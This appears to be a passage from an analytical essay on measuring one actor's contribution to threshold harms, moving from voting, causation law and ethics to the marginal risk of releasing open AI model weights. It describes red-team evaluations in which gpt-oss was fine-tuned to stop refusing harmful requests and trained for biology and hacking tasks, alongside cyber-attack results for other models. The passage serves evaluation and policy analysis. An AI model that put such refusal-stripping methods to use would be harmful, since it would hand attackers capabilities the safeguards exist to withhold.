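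About 130 million people voted that year, so Kagan's simple formula for a single trigger would have given each voter a chance of 1 in 130 million. That is fairly close to the average estimate, at about half of it, but the formula is much less accurate for individual voters. It is about thirteen times too low in New Mexico and nearly eight times too high in California.

The chance that one vote decides an election also changes between elections. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) put it at about 1 in 10 million for a close national election like that of 1992, varying about tenfold among states. A forecaster writing as pakremp later applied the 2008 method to another presidential race and got about 1 in a million for New Hampshire, ten times the 2008 figure.

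These estimates are much less reliable for one-sided races. Gelman and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution that allows for more large surprises. In Ohio, a competitive state, the chance barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. In the District of Columbia, it rose from 5 in 10<sup>85</sup> to 2 in a trillion. Both calculations used the same polls, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about how often polls are badly wrong.

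The same applies to Richard. If his sales follow the distribution that Gelman and colleagues used, again with 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000, the expected effect of a purchase is about 0.004 of a shirt, roughly 60,000 times the earlier figure. Budolfson's conclusion still holds, since 0.004 is far below one. But anyone who infers that their expected effect is small because they are far from a threshold is relying mostly on a guess about shocks that aren't in the record.

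Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports Toby Ord's proof of a lower limit on the chance of a tie. The proof assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. The peak is on the favourite's side of 50%, so an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. With n other voters there are about n/2 such results, and their probabilities add up to the underdog's chance of winning, p. The chance of a tie is therefore at least about 2p/n. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, that is 1 in 2.5 million. In a safe state p is close to zero and so is the limit, which is consistent with Gelman's statement that California's chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million.

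Ord's reasoning also applies to a catastrophe with an unknown threshold. If an actor's belief about T has a single peak and the total is still below that peak, the latest units are at least as likely to contain the threshold as any earlier units. The actor's expected effect is then at least as large as its share of the risk. So a company that thinks the most likely threshold is above the present total can't use its small share as an upper limit on its effect. The log-uniform belief in the last section doesn't meet this condition, because its probability per unit is highest at the bottom of the range, well below the total.

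Gelman and colleagues think that a 1 in 10 million chance of changing an election's outcome can justify voting, because the result affects hundreds of millions of people. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* also defends voting for this reason, if the chance is high enough and the average benefit of electing the better candidate is at least twice the cost of voting. Hedden adds that voters should discount the benefit by their doubts about which candidate is better.

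### When nothing has gone wrong so far

The company that adds 10 units of compute to other companies' 90 has the opposite problem from a voter, because it may know the total quite well but doesn't know the threshold. It does have the safe record of the 90 units, which can rule out every threshold up to 90, as the last section showed.

Under the log-uniform belief from 1 to 1,000, that leaves a 4.4% chance that the next 10 units cause the harm. The probability of any range is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, so the chance is ln(100/90) / ln(1,000/90), or 0.105/2.408.

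The company's starting belief determines whether this chance keeps falling as the safe total grows. The table below shows the chance that the next 10 units cause the harm after various totals have proved safe. In the last column, the company started with a 50% chance that there is no threshold and a log-uniform distribution over where it lies if there is one.

| Units passed safely | Uniform, 0 to 1,000 | Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000 | Log-uniform, with a 50% chance of no threshold |
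|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 370 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 900 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

Under the uniform belief, each safe unit makes the next one more dangerous, because the threshold must lie somewhere in the range that remains, and that range is shrinking. The log-uniform figure falls at first, since 10 more units are a smaller and smaller proportional increase, but rises as the total approaches 1,000. In the last column the risk keeps falling, because each safe unit is also evidence that no threshold exists. By 900 units, the chance that one exists has dropped from 50% to 1.5%.

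A company with a definite idea of where the threshold lies has even less reason to be reassured by its safe record. Suppose it thinks that T is close to 105, with a standard deviation of 5. The next 10 units then carry a 16% risk after 90 have proved safe, and an 81% risk after 100 have. The risk is higher after 100 because the next 10 units include all the levels around 105, which the company thinks are the most likely.

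### What an AI developer can know about its distance

A developer about to publish a model can run the same tests on it and on the best models that others have published, so it can estimate how far its release would raise the available level. It can't directly measure T, the level at which a real attacker with the model's help would succeed. Test scores are only indirect evidence of T.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out implies some chance that T is at or below the new model's level, but it doesn't establish how large that chance is or how much of it the new model is responsible for.

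Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is past the threshold. If the best model already available is clearly below the threshold, releasing the new one adds ten percentage points of risk. If there was already a 9% chance that the existing model was past it, the release adds only one point. In either case, the developer could truthfully say that it can't rule out that its new model is past the threshold, so to estimate its own effect, it needs to assess the existing model in the same way.

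A developer can also choose a warning level and promise to add safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer knows its distance from that level much better than its distance from T, because it wrote the definition and chose the tests. If the level is safely below T, it works like the yellow light over Kagan's butcher's counter, and the developer can stop before its next step matters. But to choose such a level, the developer needs some idea of where T is. Richard's customers are safe from causing a new print run because his surplus is large and his sales have been steady for years. A developer that can't rule out having reached the threshold has no comparable evidence that any margin remains.

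## What is one actor's effect when the threshold will be crossed anyway?

Unlike a developer that is unsure whether it has reached a threshold and whether harm will follow, some actors are sure that the harm will occur. Many of them conclude that their own part no longer matters. Whether they are right depends on what they are sure of. An actor may know only that the harm will occur, or that the threshold will be crossed by a clear margin, or that the harm will occur whatever the actor does.

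### What "anyway" has to mean

Someone who knows only that the harm will occur knows that T is at or below S. T could still lie in the gap between R and S, which makes the actor pivotal. If F(S) is again the probability that T is at or below S, the chance of that is:

P(pivotal, given that the harm occurs) = [F(S) − F(R)] / F(S)

If T is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero up to the total, this equals x/S, and the actor's expected effect equals its share of H. Other beliefs about T generally give different answers. Suppose the company that adds 10 units to the others' 90, a 10% share, learns that 100 units will cause the harm. If it started with the uniform belief used earlier, its chance of being pivotal is 10%. With the log-uniform belief from 1 to 1,000, the chance is 2.3%. If it originally thought the threshold was close to 105, the chance is 99%, because the others' 90 units would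 almost certainly have been safe on their own.

When a threshold is crossed with room to spare, the total exceeds it by a surplus, S − T. If the threshold is 95 units and the total is 100, the surplus is 5. A company that supplies 3 units could withdraw without changing the outcome, but one that supplies 10 is still pivotal, because the total would fall to 90 without it. So a surplus reduces an actor's effect to zero only if the actor's contribution is no larger than the surplus.

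An actor's effect can also be zero without a surplus that large, if someone else would replace its contribution. If the company doesn't buy its 10 units of chips and a rival does, the total is still 100. Similarly, in Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a fifth person will take his place on the platform if he goes elsewhere. But if other companies would follow this one in holding back, its decision might prevent the harm even though the surplus is several times its own contribution.

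An actor needs both a measurement of the total and a forecast of how the others would respond to know that the harm will occur whatever it does. Even the measurement can be wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate a competitor's model and relax their own safeguards as a result. But if the actor does know that the harm will occur regardless, its marginal effect on whether the harm occurs is zero, and any share above zero overstates that effect.

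### Four ways to divide one harm

Suppose companies A, B and C contribute 50, 30 and 20 units, and the threshold is 60. The total is 100, which exceeds the threshold by 40, so the harm occurs. It would still occur without B alone, which would leave 70 units, or without C alone, which would leave 80, so neither has any marginal effect. Without A, only 50 units would remain and there would be no harm. A's marginal effect is therefore all of H, although A supplied only half of the units.

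In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a group's effect among its members. For each possible order in which the companies could join one at a time, his method assigns the whole harm to the company whose arrival brings the total to the threshold. A company's Shapley value is the fraction of these orders in which it is assigned the harm.

| Order of arrival | Running total | Company that reaches 60 |
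|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A reaches the threshold in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004. If k is the smallest number of other actors who would have had to behave differently for an actor to be pivotal, that actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A is already pivotal, so its k is 0 and its degree is 1. B would have been pivotal if C had held back, because A's 50 units would not have crossed the threshold without B's 30. B's k is therefore 1 and its degree is 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 for C.

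| Company | Units | Share | Marginal effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | all of H | 4/6 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 30% | none | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C | 20 | 20% | none | 1/6 | 1/2 |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The share is the fraction of the units that a company supplied, and it would be the same with a threshold of 10 or no threshold. The marginal effect is what would change if one company alone held back. The Shapley value splits the harm into parts that sum to the whole, without assigning all of it to whichever company happened to come last. The degree of responsibility measures how close a company came to being pivotal. In an election won by eleven votes to none, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result had been six to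 five, each winning voter's degree would have been 1.

B supplied 50% more than C, but they have the same Shapley value and degree of responsibility because either company is enough to take A past 60. If a fourth company had added 5 units, it would not have been pivotal in any combination with the others. Its share would have been 5/105, or 4.8%, and all its other measures would have been zero.

If B is certain that A and C will both contribute, it would achieve nothing by holding back. If B is certain that A will contribute but thinks C has a probability q of holding back, the expected marginal effect of B holding back is q × H, which equals half of H only if q is one half. B therefore can't use 1/6 or 1/2 as an estimate of what it would achieve by holding back.

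Much of the disagreement disappears when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A is pivotal if the threshold is above 50, B if it is above 70 and C if it is above 80, so their expected marginal effects are 50%, 30% and 20% of H. Their expected Shapley values are the same, because in any order of arrival, the chance that a company's contribution crosses the threshold equals its share of the total. Each company's share is then the correct figure both for deciding what to do and for splitting the harm.

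### How courts treat a harm with too many causes

Courts normally begin by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct, which is a test of marginal effect. This test lets too many people off when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. In 1920, the Supreme Court of Minnesota rejected this defense from a railway whose fire had apparently merged with another, and held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

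Legal theorists have since developed a more exact rule, called the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2023), explains it with a measure that needs three votes and receives four. No single vote is necessary, but each belongs to a group of three that would be just enough, so each counts as a cause. Similarly, B is a cause because A and B together reach 60 and A alone does not. C is a cause for the same reason. The company with 5 units isn't a cause, since it is not needed in any set that reaches 60.

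The test identifies which actors are causes but doesn't measure how much each one matters. Katz applies it to a shopper who buys a dress made by enslaved children. The retailer sells a million of these dresses a year and would stop only if sales fell below ten thousand. He argues that she is a cause of the retailer's wrongdoing and so complicit in it. But he accepts that her contribution is tiny, and that a strong reason to avoid contributing would have to come from something other than the outcome.

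English courts had to decide who should pay when several employers had negligently exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer that breathing asbestos can cause decades later. More exposure makes the disease more likely but doesn't make it worse. Doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so these workers couldn't show that they would have avoided it without a particular employer's negligence. Under the usual test, no employer would have had to pay. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, allowed sufferers to claim from any employer who had materially increased the risk.

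Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court held each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a sufferer can recover the full amount from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others, normally in proportion to how long each exposed the worker. But for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that gets worse as the dose increases, English courts make an employer pay only for the part of the damage that its own dust caused.

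The share roughly measures the damage each employer did in asbestosis cases, but in mesothelioma cases it only determines how employers who are already liable for the whole split the compensation among themselves. B's position is weaker than a mesothelioma defendant's because B certainly added to the total. It is stronger because B knows that its units weren't needed, while nobody knows that about any employer's dust.

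A court's decision also differs from any one employer's because its rule applies to all of them. If each employer could escape liability by pointing to the others, none would have much financial reason to control its dust. A legislator who can restrain A, B and C together is comparing 100 units with none, so the marginal effect of that rule is all of H.

### What a group does together

In 1984, Parfit took a similar step in ethics by judging the two shooters' acts together rather than one by one. He defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include someone uninvolved, such as Fred Astaire, because the victim would also have lived if Astaire and both shooters had all acted differently.

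That definition excludes Astaire, but it has odd results when contributions differ in size. A could have prevented the harm alone by holding back, so A is the smallest group, even though A's 50 units would have been harmless by themselves. When contributions are equal, there may be no single smallest group. In his Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on a platform that needs four, and the rescue would have failed if any two of them had stayed away. If ten companies contribute 10 units each and the threshold is 80, any three could have prevented the harm, so there are 120 equally small groups.

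Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, raises a more basic objection. A person whose act makes no difference can deny being part of the group that does the harm, and needs a reason to think membership matters. She notes that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his further principles did not cover the acts he wanted them to cover.

Parfit's treatment of surplus help comes closer to the marginal effect. A thousand people fill a cart with water for thirsty men in the desert by each pouring in a pint. If another person then adds a pint, one pint overflows. The men would now have drunk just as much if any one of the 1,001 people had not contributed. Parfit distinguishes these people by what they knew. The first thousand had good reason to think that their water would be useful, while the latecomer can see that the cart is full and has no moral reason to add to it.

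Parfit states this rule only for benefits, and it is awkward to extend to harms. If it did apply to harms, a company that knew the threshold had been far exceeded would have no reason to hold back, just as the latecomer has no reason to pour. Yet in another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a deadly poison and Y kills him before it takes effect, and Parfit thinks Y acts wrongly even though the man was about to die. He changes his verdict if Y knows the man is already dying and kills him painlessly as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life. In that case he attributes the harm to X alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

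In *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland (2021) keeps the appeal to groups but lets its strength vary. He imagines three parties during the coronavirus pandemic. One is so crowded that the virus will certainly spread and overwhelm the hospitals, one is certainly safe, and the outcome of the third is still uncertain. In his view, the reason not to join gets stronger as the harm becomes more likely, so it is strongest at the crowded party, where one more guest changes nothing. Someone who knowingly joins that party shows indifference to the people who will suffer.

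This reason, like the share-of-the-total figure, increases with the probability of the harm, not with the guest's expected marginal effect. So Wieland may have identified something objectionable about the guest, but not an effect on the hospitals. He accepts that saving ten lives would justify joining a harmful group, and he offers no further argument to someone who thinks it doesn't matter what joining displays.

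Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that appeals to membership don't work until someone shows that the act is useful. If pouring in a pint of water does nothing to relieve the thirsty men, it is hard to see why it counts as doing one's part to relieve them. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, the donor could express that just as well by keeping the water and holding up a banner.

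### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she gives the example of people who vote for Hillary Clinton because they want her to win. She thinks these people don't imagine that their vote will decide the result, but rightly believe that it makes some small progress towards it.

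Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's conditions for an act to help. An act can help bring about an outcome if the outcome might fail to occur partly because too few people act that way, and might occur partly because enough do. Suppose passengers are bailing out a leaking ship with buckets, and infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. If the passengers succeed first, their bailing is part of what saves the ship, but it doesn't help in Nefsky's sense because the ship was never going to sink.

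On this account, an actor who knows that a threshold will be crossed anyway has no reason to hold back in order to help prevent it. Nefsky's view therefore matches the marginal effect when the outcome is settled. The two differ when the outcome is open but this actor can't change it, and her conditions seem too generous in that case. Both conditions hold for the union organizer in the previous section if she joins the day shift, where the union drive could fail for lack of organizers or succeed because it has enough. Nefsky also thinks that a reason to help is stronger when the chances are close to even, as they are on the day shift. Yet the organizer had no chance of affecting whether the day shift got a union.

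Asker objects on different grounds. Nefsky rejects expected-effect reasoning partly because the reasons it provides can be too weak to outweigh a minor convenience. But Asker argues that the strength of a reason to help also depends on how large a contribution the act could make and how open the outcome is. If other factors will probably decide the outcome, the act has only a small chance of making a small contribution, which is no stronger a reason to act than a small chance of making a difference. Nefsky could reply that reasons to help are strong by default, but then a defender of expected effects could claim the same about any chance of making a difference. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky gives.

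Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, suggests that an act can matter by making an outcome more secure, meaning further from not happening. Surplus contributions do have this effect. In the case of the ten companies with 10 units each and a threshold of 80, if one company had stayed out, two of the others could have prevented the harm by holding back. With all ten taking part, three would have to hold back.

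The extra security has an expected effect if some of the others might hold back. Suppose the harm depends on next year's total, and each of the other nine companies has an independent 10% chance of giving up its units before then. The tenth company is pivotal if exactly two of the others do, which has a probability of about 17%, while its share of the total would be about 10%. So a company whose units aren't currently needed to cross the threshold can still add more to the expected harm than its share suggests. The company knows only that the harm would occur if nobody changed course, so it would be wrong to say it knows the harm will occur anyway.

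### An actor can still change the date

In the poisoning case, Parfit notes that Y's act does make a small difference, because it shortens the victim's life by a few minutes. Similarly, an actor who adds to a growing total can make it cross a threshold sooner, even if it was certain to cross anyway.

Suppose the others' total triples every year, and one company keeps adding 10% on top of it as it grows. The combined total is always 1.1 times what it would have been, so it reaches any fixed threshold earlier by the time the others would have taken to grow by 10%. After t years of tripling, a total has grown by a factor of 3<sup>t</sup>. Setting 3<sup>t</sup> equal to 1.1 gives:

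t = ln 1.1 / ln 3 = 0.0953 / 1.0986 = 0.087 years, or about 32 days

The company can estimate this effect without knowing the threshold, T, because the calculation doesn't use it. This holds only if the total hasn't yet crossed T. The table gives the effect for additions of other sizes and for slower growth.

| Standing addition to the others' total | Crossing comes earlier if the others triple each year | Crossing comes earlier if the others double each year |
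|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 days | 5.2 days |
| 10% | 32 days | 50 days |
| 50% | 135 days | 214 days |
| 100% | 230 days | 365 days |

For small additions, the effect is almost proportional to size. Adding 10% brings the crossing forward 9.6 times as much as adding 1%. For very large contributors, the effect is less than proportional: doubling the total brings the crossing forward only about 70 times as much as adding 1%, rather than 100 times. Norcross's extra vegetarian, who brings the next cut in chicken production forward by 26 minutes, is an example of a small addition.

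The company's addition has this effect only if it grows as fast as the others' holdings. If the company adds 10 units to the others' 90 and never adds more, its share of the total shrinks. With a threshold of 1,000, those 10 units bring the crossing forward by only 3.3 days, compared with 35 days if the company's holdings had also tripled each year. The effect of a single addition depends on its size relative to the threshold, not to the total on the day of purchase.

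How much harm an earlier crossing does depends on what happens afterwards. If the harm is a fixed loss every day from then on, crossing 32 days earlier adds 32 times that daily loss. If it is a single catastrophe, the people affected lose 32 days of what they would otherwise have had, and 32 days in which someone might have found a way to prevent it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable safeguard before the threshold is crossed. Crossing 32 days (0.087 years) earlier then adds about 0.4% of H to the expected harm.

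A company with half the standing addition would have about half the effect, so small contributors' effects on timing can be compared by size. But multiplying H by the company's share of the combined total (10/110, or 9.1%) would overstate its effect about twentyfold. Relative size gives only the ratio between two companies' effects; calculating how large those effects are also requires the growth rate and the value of extra time.

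A given addition brings the crossing forward by more time when the others grow more slowly. If their total rises by 10% a year, a standing addition of 10% brings the crossing forward by a year. If their growth stops before they reach the threshold, they never cross it by themselves, and an addition that covers the remaining distance determines whether the harm occurs.

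## Should a release of model weights count by its share of all releases?

As the first section explained, only the best published AI model matters to an attacker, so models don't add up the way carbon dioxide emissions do. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming however much others have emitted, so it makes sense to add one emitter's tonnes to everyone else's.

One release of model weights can supply everyone who wants what the model can do, partly because copying is free and a million people can download the same weights without using them up. The supply is also permanent. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, noted in a 2024 study of open weights that a site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but anyone who has already downloaded it can still pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its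 model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of compute and expertise. The best model available to an amateur is therefore the best one he can afford to run or find someone to host, so the release of a small model that matches a large one can give him capabilities he didn't have before.

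For harms that depend on the best model an attacker can get, the effect of a release is the risk with it minus the risk without it, for as long as that difference lasts:

Expected harm added = [r(c) − r(M)] × L

As before, c is the capability of the new model. M is the capability the best open model would have without it. The function r gives the expected harm per year for a given capability of the best open model. L is the number of years before someone else would have published an equal model. If other developers raise M during that time, the gap between M and c narrows before an equal model closes it.

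The formula doesn't include the number of other releases. The effect falls to zero if a single rival is equally good, but even a thousand weaker rivals don't change it. L depends on the least cautious of the capable developers. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

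### A worked example with bioweapons

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a personal estimate of r. He guessed that open releases of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

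An increase of exactly 0.1 points would cause only 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase has to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics have to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt does expect a few very large disasters to account for most of the total. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

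He compares a world where such models are open with one where nobody releases any and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. The 100,000 is therefore the yearly effect of all these releases together. A single release has that effect only while no other open model can do the same.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No equal open model would appear for four months | 100,000 × 4/12 | about 33,000 in total |
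| An equal open model is already public | 100,000 × 0 | close to zero |
| One of 20 equal open models, counted by its share | 100,000 × 1/20 | 5,000 a year |

A developer deciding whether to publish can use the 33,000 or the zero, because each measures the difference its release makes. The 5,000 does not, since it is the same for the developer who published first, when no amateur could get this help, and the one who published twentieth, when anyone could. It also keeps adding up indefinitely, so after ten years the twentieth developer's share is 50,000 deaths, although its release changed almost nothing.

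The share also depends on which models count as releases. CFG reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. If all of them counted, each would be responsible for half a death a year.

Shares worked for the butcher's customer, who didn't know how many sales the butcher had already made that day. They don't work for a developer that doesn't know its place in the order of releases. Suppose that twenty developers will finish equal models four months apart, and that each is equally likely to take any place in the order. Only the first has an effect, since the first model would still be available if any of the others held back. A developer's expected effect is then a twentieth of 33,000 deaths, or about 1,700 in total, whereas counting by share gives 5,000 every year.

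A developer usually doesn't know whether its model is past the threshold. In an earlier example, the developer thought there was a 10% chance that its new model was past it and a 9% chance that an existing open model was. With a four-month lead, the release would add 1% of 33,000, or about 330 expected deaths.

### Where the marginal-risk test came from

The usual way of assessing open models by what they add comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search.

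Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an assessor first identifies a specific threat, such as phishing, and the people who might carry it out. The assessor then works out how much of this risk exists without open models and how well present defences cope with it, before looking for evidence that open models add to it. Finally, the assessor judges how easily society could defend itself against any new risk and states the assumptions behind the result. The researchers used the framework to examine seven earlier studies, on subjects that included disinformation and voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

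The NTIA adopted a stricter version of marginal risk in its 2024 report. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public.

Comparing open models with closed ones helps a government decide whether to restrict open weights in general. A developer deciding whether to publish a model also has to compare it with weights already released, because those will still be available if the developer withholds its own.

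The NTIA warned that its approach doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. The warning makes sense if those systems are closed, though it seems to conflict with the zero in the table. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can do either to released weights. Suppose a poorly safeguarded closed service already gives amateurs the same help, its owner will fix it in a month, and the next equivalent open model will come out in four months. A new open release would then add no expected deaths in the first month and about 25,000 over the following three.

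### The lag behind closed models is not the lead over open ones

People often describe open models by how far they trail the best closed ones. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

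Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leading model in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model's central score must be higher than the leader's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also cautions that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

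The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far open models lag behind closed ones in carrying out computer attacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI says readers can't draw conclusions about other capabilities from these results, so the lag in biology can't be inferred from them.

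AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can run similarly capable models without safeguards. A company at the closed frontier could also use the lag to estimate its own lead. If the company published the weights of its best model today, and open models would otherwise have stayed four months behind, L would be about four months. The 33,000 in the table would then apply if the model was past the threshold.

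Most developers that publish weights are not at the closed frontier, so they can learn little about L from the lag. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, for example, it was 7 points behind Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index, but less than one point ahead of an open Qwen model from July. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 passed it eight weeks later. One would estimate what DeepSeek's release added from the lead of less than a point and the eight weeks. Even if a threshold lay within that lead, eight weeks at Greenblatt's rate would come to about 15,000 expected deaths. Epoch's margins of error are also wide enough that the lead may not have existed.

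A general index can also rank models differently from a test of the dangerous capability. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scores lower than DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were both released earlier. Yet it beat both on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach what the company calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

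In the formula's terms, OpenAI was asking whether c was below the threshold and whether it was above M. If c was below the threshold or no higher than M, the release had no effect through the best available model. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as meaningful help that lets novices create known biological threats, which is close to the level Greenblatt had in mind.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tests how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model. The assumed attacker has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, on biology problems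 and another on 264 hacking challenges.

In biology they compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse requests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
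| Long questions on creating a threat | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better than all three |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, so these results suggested that gpt-oss was also below it. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but didn't significantly advance the frontier.

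The comparison with open models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI trained its own model to do harm but tested the rival models without such training, so the real M was higher than the measured M. In a fairer comparison, which used the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

A small lead doesn't mean a model is harmless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best models on the tacit-knowledge test, including open ones, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. OpenAI's researchers advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small steps can add up over a series of releases.

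In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the test doesn't measure whether gpt-oss is ahead of other open models, or by how much. The results are reassuring because the model's absolute ability was low. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

### Comparable tests in 2026

The closest later comparison with another open model, also about hacking, is in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It came out days before Moonshot AI was due to publish Kimi K3's weights. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, while GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for such work, scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3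 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American closed models averaged 28.5.

The assessment focused more on the 11.5-step gap between K3 and the closed models, but the effect of the release depends on the six-step gap between K3 and GLM-5.2. Averages may also hide the most important result, which is that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests. If the harm requires finishing the attack, the marginal effect is the increase in the chance of finishing, and a few extra steps in the other nine attempts add nothing. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it is hard to say what a real attacker would gain.

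Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged Muse Spark, a closed model, likely to reach the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before safeguards are applied. An open release would make some of those safeguards ineffective. The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open model that followed in August 2026, rates its chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate. If that rating is right and the threshold is above it, the release adds little to the risk that depends on the best available model, whatever other developers have published.

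No developer appears to have published a 2026 counterpart to OpenAI's biology tests, in which OpenAI deliberately trained a model for harm and compared it with other open models. Open models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 now scores almost 11 points above gpt-oss on Epoch's index, but much less is public about what each release has added in biology.

### What the best available model leaves out

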